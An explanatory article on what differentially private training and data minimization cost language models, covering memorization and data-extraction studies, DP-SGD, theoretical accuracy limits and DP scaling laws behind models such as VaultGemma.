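# What privacy-preserving training costs language models in capability and alignment

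## Privacy-preserving training and how its cost is measured

Privacy-preserving training is a group of methods for building machine-learning models that reveal little about any individual in their training data. Developers of large language models have two main options. They can add calibrated random noise during training, which provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy (DP), or they can include less personal data in training, which is called data minimization. Because the model learns less about each record, it may predict text less well or need more computing power to train. It may also change in ways that matter to users, for instance by stating more falsehoods or refusing the wrong requests.

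### Memorization

Language models pose a privacy risk because they can memorize passages of their training text and reproduce them when given a suitable prompt. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, repeated people's contact details word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes this early result and the conditions that make such leaks more likely. Models are more likely to leak text that is rare or that appears many times in the training data. Larger models leak more than smaller ones, and longer prompts extract more memorized text.

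An attacker needs very little information to extract personal data from a language model. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, was prompted 5,000 times with an email header whose From, To and Subject lines were empty. Over three runs, its replies contained an average of 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in its training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted the Pythia family of models with the words that came just before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the original documents. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

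Counts like these need a control, because a model that predicts text well will sometimes produce a string it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how readily a model produces training text with how readily it produces similar text from outside the training set. On Wikipedia passages, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token endings (a token is a word or a piece of one) about 24% as often as endings from its training data. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was ordinary predictability. Some of the 374 Enron addresses could also be good guesses, since company addresses tend to follow a pattern.

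Researchers also disagree about how much verbatim recall matters. *Position* (2025) argues that the threat from pretraining text is overstated, because developers usually train on vast, diverse collections in few passes, and exact extraction tends to require considerable repetition. This argument is reasonable for an obscure web page, but less reassuring for an address in the signature of every message its owner posted, or for a small private dataset that a model trains on several times.

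The data at risk depends on the stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens across a very large body of text, and any web text used can contain personal details that nobody meant to include. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, task-specific set, which may be a hospital's notes or a company's customer messages. Preference training then pushes the model toward the responses that people favoured when they compared two answers to the same prompt. These choices contain opinions, and Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that someone's choices on politically charged prompts can expose their beliefs or group membership.

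### What differential privacy guarantees

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The definition, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, compares two training runs. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let M be the training procedure, which involves randomness, so that it can produce many different models from the same data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

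$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the output could not depend on the data, so the model would learn nothing from it.

The privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, gives ε a more tangible reading. Suppose an observer knows every record in the dataset except one and wants to know whether that last record was there. The observer starts with some suspicion, looks at the trained model, and updates. If δ is zero, the odds after looking are at most e^ε times the odds before, as Ted writes it out elsewhere. For three values of ε that recur in the research on language models, the arithmetic gives these ceilings:

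| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can grow | A 10% suspicion can become at most | A 50% suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

ε = 8 looks almost worthless on this reading, yet many published papers use values in that range. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications. Above 10, they would want other evidence of protection before releasing a model. They concede that the middle category is based largely on what practitioners can achieve without ruining their models.

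A single (ε, δ) pair can understate the protection that private training provides. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who tries to identify which examples were in the training set and accepts a 10% rate of false alarms. For one private training run, the pair alone guarantees only that the attacker identifies at most 99.95% of the members. The full mathematical description of the same run lowers that limit to 61%. Gomez and colleagues prefer that researchers report μ, which expresses the difficulty of the attacker's task as that of telling apart two bell curves whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart.

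The δ term loosens the guarantee slightly. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability with which the plain ε bound may fail. They prefer it to be below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one random record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The usual training algorithm does not fail this badly, because when its ε bound breaks, a somewhat looser one still holds. But δ still affects comparisons between ε values. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, gives the example of a Gaussian-noise mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

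Two properties make the definition useful in practice. Privacy losses add up predictably, so two releases with budget ε each have a total privacy loss of at most 2ε. The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does to the finished model, as long as they don't go back to the private data. But it covers only what the presence of one record changes. A private model can still learn that heavy drinkers have a higher risk of some cancer, and a person who knows a friend's drinking habits can still infer that the friend is at higher risk.

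### The privacy unit

A privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record, called the privacy unit. This unit might be a person, a document, or a stretch of text of fixed length. The choice is fairly natural for images but harder for text, which has no natural boundaries. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a basic implementation protects one row of a training batch, whose length the engineers chose for reasons other than privacy. The same ε therefore gives quite different guarantees for rows of 32 tokens and rows of 128 tokens.

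If a developer guarantees ε = 2 per sequence and one person's writing fills 50 sequences in the training set, removing that person means removing 50 records, each of which can multiply an observer's odds by up to e². Ignoring δ, the bound for the person is ε = 100, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With δ included, the general rule for groups of records guarantees no protection here. A more exact calculation for a specific algorithm would give a less extreme figure, but the person would still get far weaker protection than any single sequence.

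According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a language model it pretrained with DP, the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one 1,024-token sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Sinha and McKenna add that protecting each user would be better where data maps clearly onto users. Developers can do that by limiting the combined influence of all of a user's examples. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid the distinction by assuming that each individual contributes exactly one sequence, which is not true of web text. The protected unit can also be narrower than a record. Preference privacy, for example, hides only which of two responses a person chose and treats the text as public.

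### DP-SGD, step by step

The standard way to meet the definition is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Abadi and colleagues developed the version that made it practical for neural networks. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on them, and takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD limits how much each example can influence that step and adds noise to mask the influence that remains.

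1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N examples in the dataset enters independently with the same probability, so the batch has an expected size B.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that records how the error on that example responds to a change in each parameter.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
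4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size B, and move the parameters against the result by an amount that the learning rate η sets.
7. Record the privacy spent in this step, and repeat.

In a notation close to that of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), steps 3 to 6 make up a single update of the parameters θ at step t:

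$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\left(\sum_{x_i\in B_t} g_t(x_i)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_t(x_i)\rVert_2}\right)+z_t\right),\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

Here g_t(x_i) is the gradient on example x_i and B_t is the batch. Clipping makes the guarantee possible because it ensures that adding or removing a document shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise has a scale proportional to C. Without clipping, one unusual document could produce a gradient too large for any sensible amount of noise to hide. Dividing by the batch size B shrinks the noise as well as the gradient sum, which is why McKenna and colleagues track the noise-batch ratio, the noise multiplier divided by B, as a guide to how well a private model will learn.

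The last step is to calculate the total privacy loss. Each update leaks a little information, and a privacy accountant converts the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability and the number of updates into a total ε for a chosen δ. Better accounting can prove a much smaller ε for the same training run. For 10,000 updates that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem available in 2016 gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' new accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. A published ε is therefore a proven upper bound on the privacy loss, and part of the progress in private training has come from better proofs.

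The reported ε can also be a bound for a slightly different algorithm from the one used in training. The usual accounting assumes the independent sampling of step 1, but many training pipelines shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that numerous papers report the ε for independent sampling anyway, a practice they trace to the experiments of Abadi and colleagues. They consider it plausible that shuffling protects privacy about as well, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

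### Data minimization

The other family of methods changes the training data and leaves the training algorithm alone. Developers delete documents that contain personal data, remove duplicates, mask names and numbers, or replace real records with artificial ones. Based on their Pythia results, Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressively filtering and anonymizing pretraining data. They also built pattern-matching rules to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

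Filtering sensitive items out of the training data protects the items it catches better than DP does. A model cannot memorize a phone number that appears nowhere in its training data, whereas DP only limits how much the number's presence affects the model. But a rule that recognizes email addresses by their format can miss a paragraph in which someone describes a neighbour's illness, and data minimization usually comes with no bound on what a model reveals about the text that remains. DP's guarantee covers that paragraph even if nobody has recognized it as sensitive, and it also holds against future attacks.

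Each method is strong roughly where the other is weak. Ponomareva and colleagues note that DP's guarantee for a record weakens when the record is repeated. Repeated text is also what models memorize most readily. Removing duplicates, which they mention as an effective tool outside DP, addresses this problem directly. Developers can combine the two methods. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering out certain personal information before private training began. Neither method settles whether people consented to the use of their writing, or whether something a person said in one setting should turn up in another.

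### Capability, compute and behaviour

"The cost of privacy" can refer to three things. The most familiar is a drop in capability. Researchers measure capability by the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, or by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The utility gap is the difference on these measures between a private model and a comparable non-private one.

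The second is compute, because DP-SGD needs a gradient for each example, while ordinary software calculates one for the whole batch. Ponomareva and colleagues report that a naive implementation can run slower by orders of magnitude, although good engineering has cut the slowdown to about 1.5 times and, in one case, to 25%. Memory is a harder limit for big models. Jiang and colleagues put the gradient of a single preference example at more than 100 gigabytes for a model with over 30 billion parameters. Private training also works best with very large batches, so total compute grows even when each example needs little extra.

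Developers can trade computation for accuracy. At a fixed privacy budget, larger batches, more steps or more data usually recover some of the lost accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore think the right question is usually how much data and computation an acceptable result would take, not whether DP will "work" for a model. A paper that reports a small utility gap may have used much more computation to achieve it.

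The third effect to measure is on behaviour, which benchmark averages can miss. Behaviour includes how often a model asserts false things, whether it treats social groups differently, how well it withstands hostile inputs or corrupted training data, and its refusal calibration, which is how well it declines harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. There is reason to suspect that privacy affects some of these. A training procedure that keeps a model from learning a stranger's phone number from one document will also keep it from learning an obscure historical date from one document, because the procedure does not distinguish between the two. Whether the effect is large enough to notice has to be tested, and privacy may improve some behaviours and worsen others.

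### What a cost figure needs beside it

Ponomareva and colleagues collected several early results that show how a percentage alone can mislead. One team pretrained the language model T5 with ε = 6.06 and saw a 34% relative drop in pretraining performance. Another pretrained BERT with ε = 5.36 and saw a 14% drop. A third fine-tuned RoBERTa with ε = 6.7 and saw a drop of about 3%. Although the privacy budgets are close, these percentages don't show that privacy harms T5 more than twice as much as BERT, or that it barely affects fine-tuning.

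The privacy guarantees for T5, BERT and RoBERTa aren't directly comparable. T5's guarantee protects units of 626 tokens and BERT's protects units of 128, so T5's covers almost five times as much text per record. The guide lists RoBERTa's unit length as unknown. RoBERTa's private training also started from a model already trained without privacy on public English text, which its guarantee doesn't cover. The 34% figure depends on what is measured, since after ordinary, non-private fine-tuning, the private T5 did as well on the final task as its non-private counterpart.

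Measuring the effect of privacy also requires a matched baseline, which is a non-private model with the same data, size and training recipe, so that only privacy differs. An example from image recognition comes close to this. The best private model that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data, while the same architecture trained without privacy reached 76.8%. If the non-private model had used a newer architecture or more photographs, the gap would also have included gains unrelated to privacy.

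McKenna and colleagues find that, for a given amount of computation, the best model size under DP is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. A well-matched comparison at equal size isolates the effect of the noise and clipping, but it leaves out the larger model that the developer could have trained with the same computation and no privacy. A developer deciding whether to adopt private training also needs to know how the private model compares with that larger one.

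## Why privacy costs accuracy in theory

Part of the cost of private training follows directly from the DP-SGD update. Clipping keeps the average gradient of a batch to a length of at most C. It is usually much shorter, because different examples pull the parameters in different directions. The noise has no such limit. After division by the batch size B, each parameter receives independent noise with standard deviation σC/B, and over a model with d parameters the noise has a total length of about

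$$\frac{\sigma C}{B}\sqrt{d}.$$

A larger model therefore gets longer noise, while the limit on its gradient stays at C.

### Noise and signal in one update

Batch size strongly affects how much noise each update contains. Sinha and McKenna's team trained VaultGemma, which has about one billion parameters, with a noise multiplier σ of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the noise in each update had a length of about 0.04C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the length would be about 19C, at least 19 times that of the average gradient.

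This comparison holds σ fixed, not ε. A smaller batch includes any given record less often, so the same σ over the same number of updates would give a stronger guarantee, and the developer could lower σ and still meet the original ε. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023) show in *TAN Without a Burn* that, within a certain range of settings, the privacy budget depends only on the total amount of noise injected over training. But matching VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio with a batch of 1,024 would require σ ≈ 0.001, and noise that weak would hide almost nothing about a record.

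The noise also does less damage than its total length suggests, because it spreads over a billion directions and very little of it lies along the gradient. In the example with 1,024 sequences, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.0006C. Nearly all of the noise moves the model perpendicular to the gradient, which does harm only if the loss is sensitive to those moves.

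DP-SGD's noise hides patterns that appear in only one record but barely disturbs patterns that many records share. In any one direction, a single record can move the average gradient by at most C/B, and the noise has standard deviation σC/B. The record's signal is therefore at most 1/σ standard deviations, or about 1.6 for VaultGemma, whatever the batch size. If 1% of the sequences in a VaultGemma batch share a pattern and all push the average the same way, their joint signal can reach about 8,400 standard deviations.

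### Why fine-tuning does better than the parameter count suggests

Early theory suggested that private training would work poorly for large models. For convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, researchers had proved that the worst-case error due to privacy grows in proportion to √d/(εn), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Yet by 2022 several teams had privately fine-tuned large pretrained models with only moderate drops in accuracy, and better pretrained models, which tended to be larger, performed better.

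Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* Suppose that nearly all of every gradient lies within a few directions. Let G_k be a limit on the length of the part that lies outside the k most important ones, so that G_0 limits the whole gradient. If G_k falls at least as fast as G_0/k^c for some c above 1/2, the excess training loss under DP-SGD is at most proportional to

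$$G_0 D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The number of parameters does not appear. With c = 1, eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. DP-SGD doesn't need to know which directions matter, because noise in the others hardly changes the loss.

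The proof needs several conditions:

- The loss is convex.
- The same directions dominate wherever the parameters are.
- The parameters can move freely. If the algorithm has to keep them inside a bounded region, the older worst-case bounds still grow with d, even when the gradients lie in few directions.
- D does not grow with the model. Pretraining plausibly helps here, since it starts fine-tuning near a good solution.

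The number of updates in the proof still rises with d, so a larger model may need more computation to reach the same error.

Language models don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Li and colleagues therefore measured the gradients of language models during fine-tuning and found that most of the gradient lay along a few directions. They call this a possible explanation for the success of private fine-tuning, and that caution seems appropriate. Their measurements don't cover pretraining, where a model has far more to learn and its gradients may spread across more directions.

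If only a few gradient directions matter, a developer can add noise to those alone. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that projects each gradient onto a small set of directions, adds noise there, and maps the result back to the full model. With 1,000 directions, a batch of 1,024 and σ = 0.614, the noise would have a length of about 0.02C instead of 19C. Jiang and colleagues show that the choice between two responses affects the gradient along only one direction, so a developer who needs only preference privacy can add noise to that direction alone.

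The projection also discards everything outside the chosen directions. This is harmless if nothing useful lies there, but learning a fact that appears in only one document may well require a direction that few other examples use.

### Rare cases and the need to memorize

How much accuracy a model loses by missing rare cases depends on how many there are. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies a classifier whose data come from many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common, many are rare, and the learner does not know in advance how common each one is.

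In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. One such example may represent a group that makes up about 1/n of future cases, so that learning its label would noticeably improve accuracy, while another may be an outlier that will never come up again. With only one example of each, the learner cannot tell which is which, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both. For the same reason, it sometimes has to memorize wrong labels.

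Memorization here has a narrower meaning than reproducing text. An algorithm memorizes an example's label if it predicts that label much more often when the example is in the training data than when it isn't. Feldman proves that

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of single examples it gets wrong}),$$

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. He works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and each one that the algorithm fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that cannot memorize does about 7 percentage points worse.

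Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization. Suppose the best guess of an example's label from the rest of the data would be right with probability p. Feldman shows that a model trained privately on data that includes the example predicts its label correctly with probability at most e^ε·p + δ, averaged over the labels the example might have had. This limit depends heavily on how many labels are plausible. The table gives the limit when all plausible labels are equally likely and δ is negligible.

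| ε | 10 possible answers | 10,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.07% |
| 8 | no limit | 30% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't limit how well a model can learn a yes-or-no label from one record, but it does limit how well the model can learn an unguessable surname. A real private model may learn much less than the guarantee allows. The limit rises quickly when several records contain the same fact, because the guarantee is weaker for a group of records.

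By this argument, privacy reduces accuracy only when the model can't infer a rare label from general patterns and learning one example improves predictions for others of its kind. Even then, the loss is negligible if few subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets. Removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy, and they found many pairs of unusual images in which the model's success on a test image depended on one similar training image. This is good evidence that the theory applies to image classifiers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

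### Memorizing irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that an accurate model cannot always memorize only a record's label and discard the rest. One of their problems is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped by noise. The model must then predict the bit that follows a different cut-off point.

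A learner with only one example from a subpopulation cannot determine which bit it will have to predict, or which of the example's bits are errors. To minimize its error, it has to store nearly all of the bits, including the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues prove that for problems like this, any learner with close to the lowest possible error must retain an amount of information about its particular training set proportional to nd, the size of the whole dataset. The result holds for every training algorithm and every type of model.

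Differential privacy limits how much of this information a model can store, so a private learner cannot always match the best non-private one. To match it, the learner would have to store the peculiar details of unique records, which are also the details people are most likely to want protected. But the theorem concerns information present in the model, which an attacker may or may not be able to extract. It also assumes that subpopulations are independent, a large simplification for natural language, where learning about one topic often helps with the next.

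More data reduces the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) consider a learner that must recognize members of a cluster after seeing n examples from it. When the clusters follow a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, an accurate learner must memorize at least on the order of d/n bits about its examples. In a task from Brown and colleagues' paper, the requirement falls much faster, by roughly a factor of four with each extra example. Feldman and colleagues note that a language model predicting the next token is also a classifier, and that it tends to represent similar contexts as nearby points. Clusters are therefore a sensible way to think about text, though nobody has shown that real text meets the assumptions of the proofs.

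These results suggest that a private model needs several independent records to learn a rare fact, while a non-private model might need only one. Privacy may reduce accuracy further on tasks that combine rare facts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. Feldman's count of missed single examples would not include this benefit.

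### A noise floor for DP-SGD

The long-tail results apply to any private learner. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, look at the standard algorithm in particular and ask how small σ can be before its guarantee becomes weak. They analyze a single pass through the data, shuffled and divided into M equal batches. Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Someone who guesses has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1. If s is the lowest sum that any attacker can achieve, at least one of these must hold:

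$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\le\frac12+\frac{1}{4\sqrt{\pi\ln M}}.$$

With 1,000 batches the floor for σ is about 0.27, and below it an attacker can get the sum down to 0.55.

The proof assumes a well-informed attacker who sees every noisy update and knows the combined gradient of all the other records in each batch. Subtracting these known gradients leaves M numbers, one per batch, which are all pure noise if the target record was absent. If it was present, one of them is higher by 1/σ standard deviations, as long as the record's gradient reaches the full clipping length C. The largest of M noise values is typically close to √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so the shifted number tends to stand out when 1/σ is larger than that. Ertan and van Dijk show that the same floor applies when each record enters batches independently at random, although the attacker's guaranteed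 advantage over guessing is then about 37% smaller.

Ordinary users of a finished model have less information than the theorem's worst-case attacker, so the theorem does not show that they could identify anyone. It does limit what a developer can prove, because standard values of ε are guarantees against that attacker. Ertan and van Dijk say that their result does not make private learning infeasible, and they attribute the limitation to the assumptions about the attacker.

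The theorem by itself implies only that ε must be about 1 or more when σ is below the floor, and an ε of about 1 is not alarming by the usual standards. More precise calculations at the floor itself give much larger values. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with batches of 128 and σ ≈ 0.29, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25 passes.

The theorem does not rule out a model like VaultGemma. One pass through its 13 trillion training tokens takes about 24,500 batches, which puts the floor on σ near 0.22. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, almost three times that. The noise in each update also depends on σ divided by the batch size B, so a developer can keep σ above the floor and still have little noise by using very large batches.

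Ertan and van Dijk's own experiments are consistent with this. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes, with σ set at the floor for each batch size:

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The gap shrinks as the batches grow, even though σ rises. But with batches of 4,096, 25 passes over the data give only about 300 updates, and the non-private model performs worse too. Large batches therefore help most when a developer has enough data and computation to keep the number of updates high. The experiments kept most training settings at the values that worked best without privacy, so well-tuned private training would probably lose less accuracy than these results show.

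### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results predicts how many benchmark points a private language model will lose. The bounds for convex problems leave out constant factors, and Feldman's formula requires the frequency of every subpopulation, which nobody knows for web text. Researchers have had to measure the relationship between noise, model size and loss by training many models.

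Theory gives more guidance about where the losses should fall. A model should still learn grammar and common knowledge, but it should be less accurate on facts that appear in only a handful of records and on small groups of people. It should probably still learn a habit that thousands of examples teach, such as refusing to help build a weapon, but it may miss a subtle exception that appears in only a few. The theorems don't cover what a model does when it has failed to learn something, such as whether it admits that it doesn't know the answer or makes one up.

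## Scaling experiments and models pretrained with differential privacy

Developers of ordinary language models plan large training runs with scaling laws. These formulas, based on many smaller runs, predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. The usual ones have no term for privacy noise, so they work poorly for planning runs with DP. McKenna and colleagues trained many small models with different amounts of noise and derived a new law from the results. Google used a revised version of it to plan VaultGemma, the largest openly released language model pretrained entirely with DP.

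### The grid of small models

The experiments used BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens in a passage. The models ranged from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and trained for up to 128,000 steps on sequences of 512 tokens. McKenna and colleagues tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻²³ (about one ten-millionth) to 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), and also trained models without noise. They recorded the loss every 100 steps.

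Every run in this grid used a batch of 1,024 sequences, although private training usually needs far larger batches. McKenna and colleagues assumed that noise and batch size affect the loss almost entirely through the ratio of noise to batch size. If so, a run with a ratio of one in a million can stand in for one with a batch of 500,000 and a noise multiplier σ of 0.5. The smaller-batch run provides no useful privacy itself, but it shows how well a model learns with that much noise relative to batch size.

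The measurements were uneven, so the team smoothed them and adjusted them so that the loss never rose with more steps or fell with more noise. They then extended each curve beyond 128,000 steps with a formula for the loss L after T steps:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{T^{\alpha}}.$$

They estimated the constants E, A and α separately for each model size and noise level. They then interpolated between the measured points to predict the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio within the range of the grid.

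They also tried to fit all the results with one equation by adding a noise term to a standard scaling law. It predicted low losses well but failed for the noisiest runs, because the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases and the equation used a power law. Interpolation avoids this problem, but it can't predict the loss of a model larger than any in the grid.

### From three budgets to a training plan

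A developer who uses the law starts with a compute budget, a privacy budget and a data budget, which is the number of records N. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, or FLOPs, and is approximately

$$6\times M\times B\times S\times T,$$

for a model with M parameters, a batch of B sequences, S tokens per sequence and T steps. McKenna and colleagues use the same formula with and without privacy, because clipping and noise add little arithmetic in an efficient implementation. The developer then works out a plan as follows:

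1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use the whole compute budget.
2. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target ε, and divide it by the batch size.
3. Look up the predicted loss for that model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest loss.

The same compute can pay for very different plans. Each of these three takes about 10¹⁹ FLOPs:

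| Model | Parameters | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 |
| BERT-Medium | 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 |

The BERT-Large plan is close to what an ordinary scaling law would recommend, but with ten million records it gives very poor results at most values of ε. A plan from the new law does about as well as the best of the three with 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a fifth of the compute. Plans from the new law can match BERT-Large with less than a hundredth of its compute.

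Small models do better under DP because they leave compute for larger batches. With the same compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters can use a batch ten times as large. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise that DP adds to the average gradient. Without that noise, a very large batch is wasteful because the extra examples barely change the average.

This benefit has a limit, because a larger batch also needs a higher σ to keep the same ε. At first σ hardly has to rise, so doubling the batch nearly halves the noise-batch ratio. Eventually σ has to rise almost as fast as the batch, and doubling the batch gains almost nothing. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule from Ponomareva and colleagues that this change happens at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T). For N = 10 million records, ε = 4 and T = 11,000 steps, that is about 190,000, close to the scaling law's recommended 220,000 for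 that case.

At 10²² FLOPs, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best non-private one has about 10 billion. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues typically find a good ratio between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of about 20 without privacy.

Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to detect whether a record was in the training data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for non-private training. Developers still have some freedom, because many training plans come within 1% of the lowest loss. McKenna and colleagues suggest choosing the smaller model among these, since it costs less to run.

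### What more data, compute or a larger ε buys

For a given dataset and ε, extra compute eventually stops helping. The table shows roughly where that happens in selected cases, with the lowest loss that the law predicts:

| Records | ε | Compute at which gains level off (FLOPs) | Loss | Parameters | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 |
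| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 78,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 70 million | 740,000 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.20 | 330 million | 1,100,000 |

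A loss of 2.81 means the model gives the correct hidden token a geometric mean probability of about 6%. At a loss of 1.66, the probability is about 19%.

Collecting more data is a much better way to lower the loss than weakening the privacy guarantee. Starting from ten million records and ε = 4, collecting ten times as many records lowers the loss to 1.66. Raising ε to 64 with the original records lowers the loss equally but gives up nearly all of the formal protection. Elsewhere in McKenna and colleagues' results, ten times the data also has roughly the same effect as a sixteenfold increase in ε. With either change, the developer needs over a hundred times as much compute to get the full benefit.

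With a billion records, ε has little effect on the loss, which falls only from 1.23 to 1.20 when ε rises from 4 to 64. But even at that scale, a developer training without DP could use the same compute to train a much larger model. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model optimally with DP could take data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs. Under an ordinary scaling law, the best use of that compute would be a model of about 20 billion parameters, trained on about two billion examples.

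The figures for small datasets are probably optimistic because they assume that repeated text is as useful as new text. The models in the experiments made less than one pass through their data, but the plan for ten million records at ε = 4 calls for training on about 2.4 billion sequences, so the model would see each record around 240 times. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their set-up better represents a guarantee for whole users, each of whom can supply unlimited new text.

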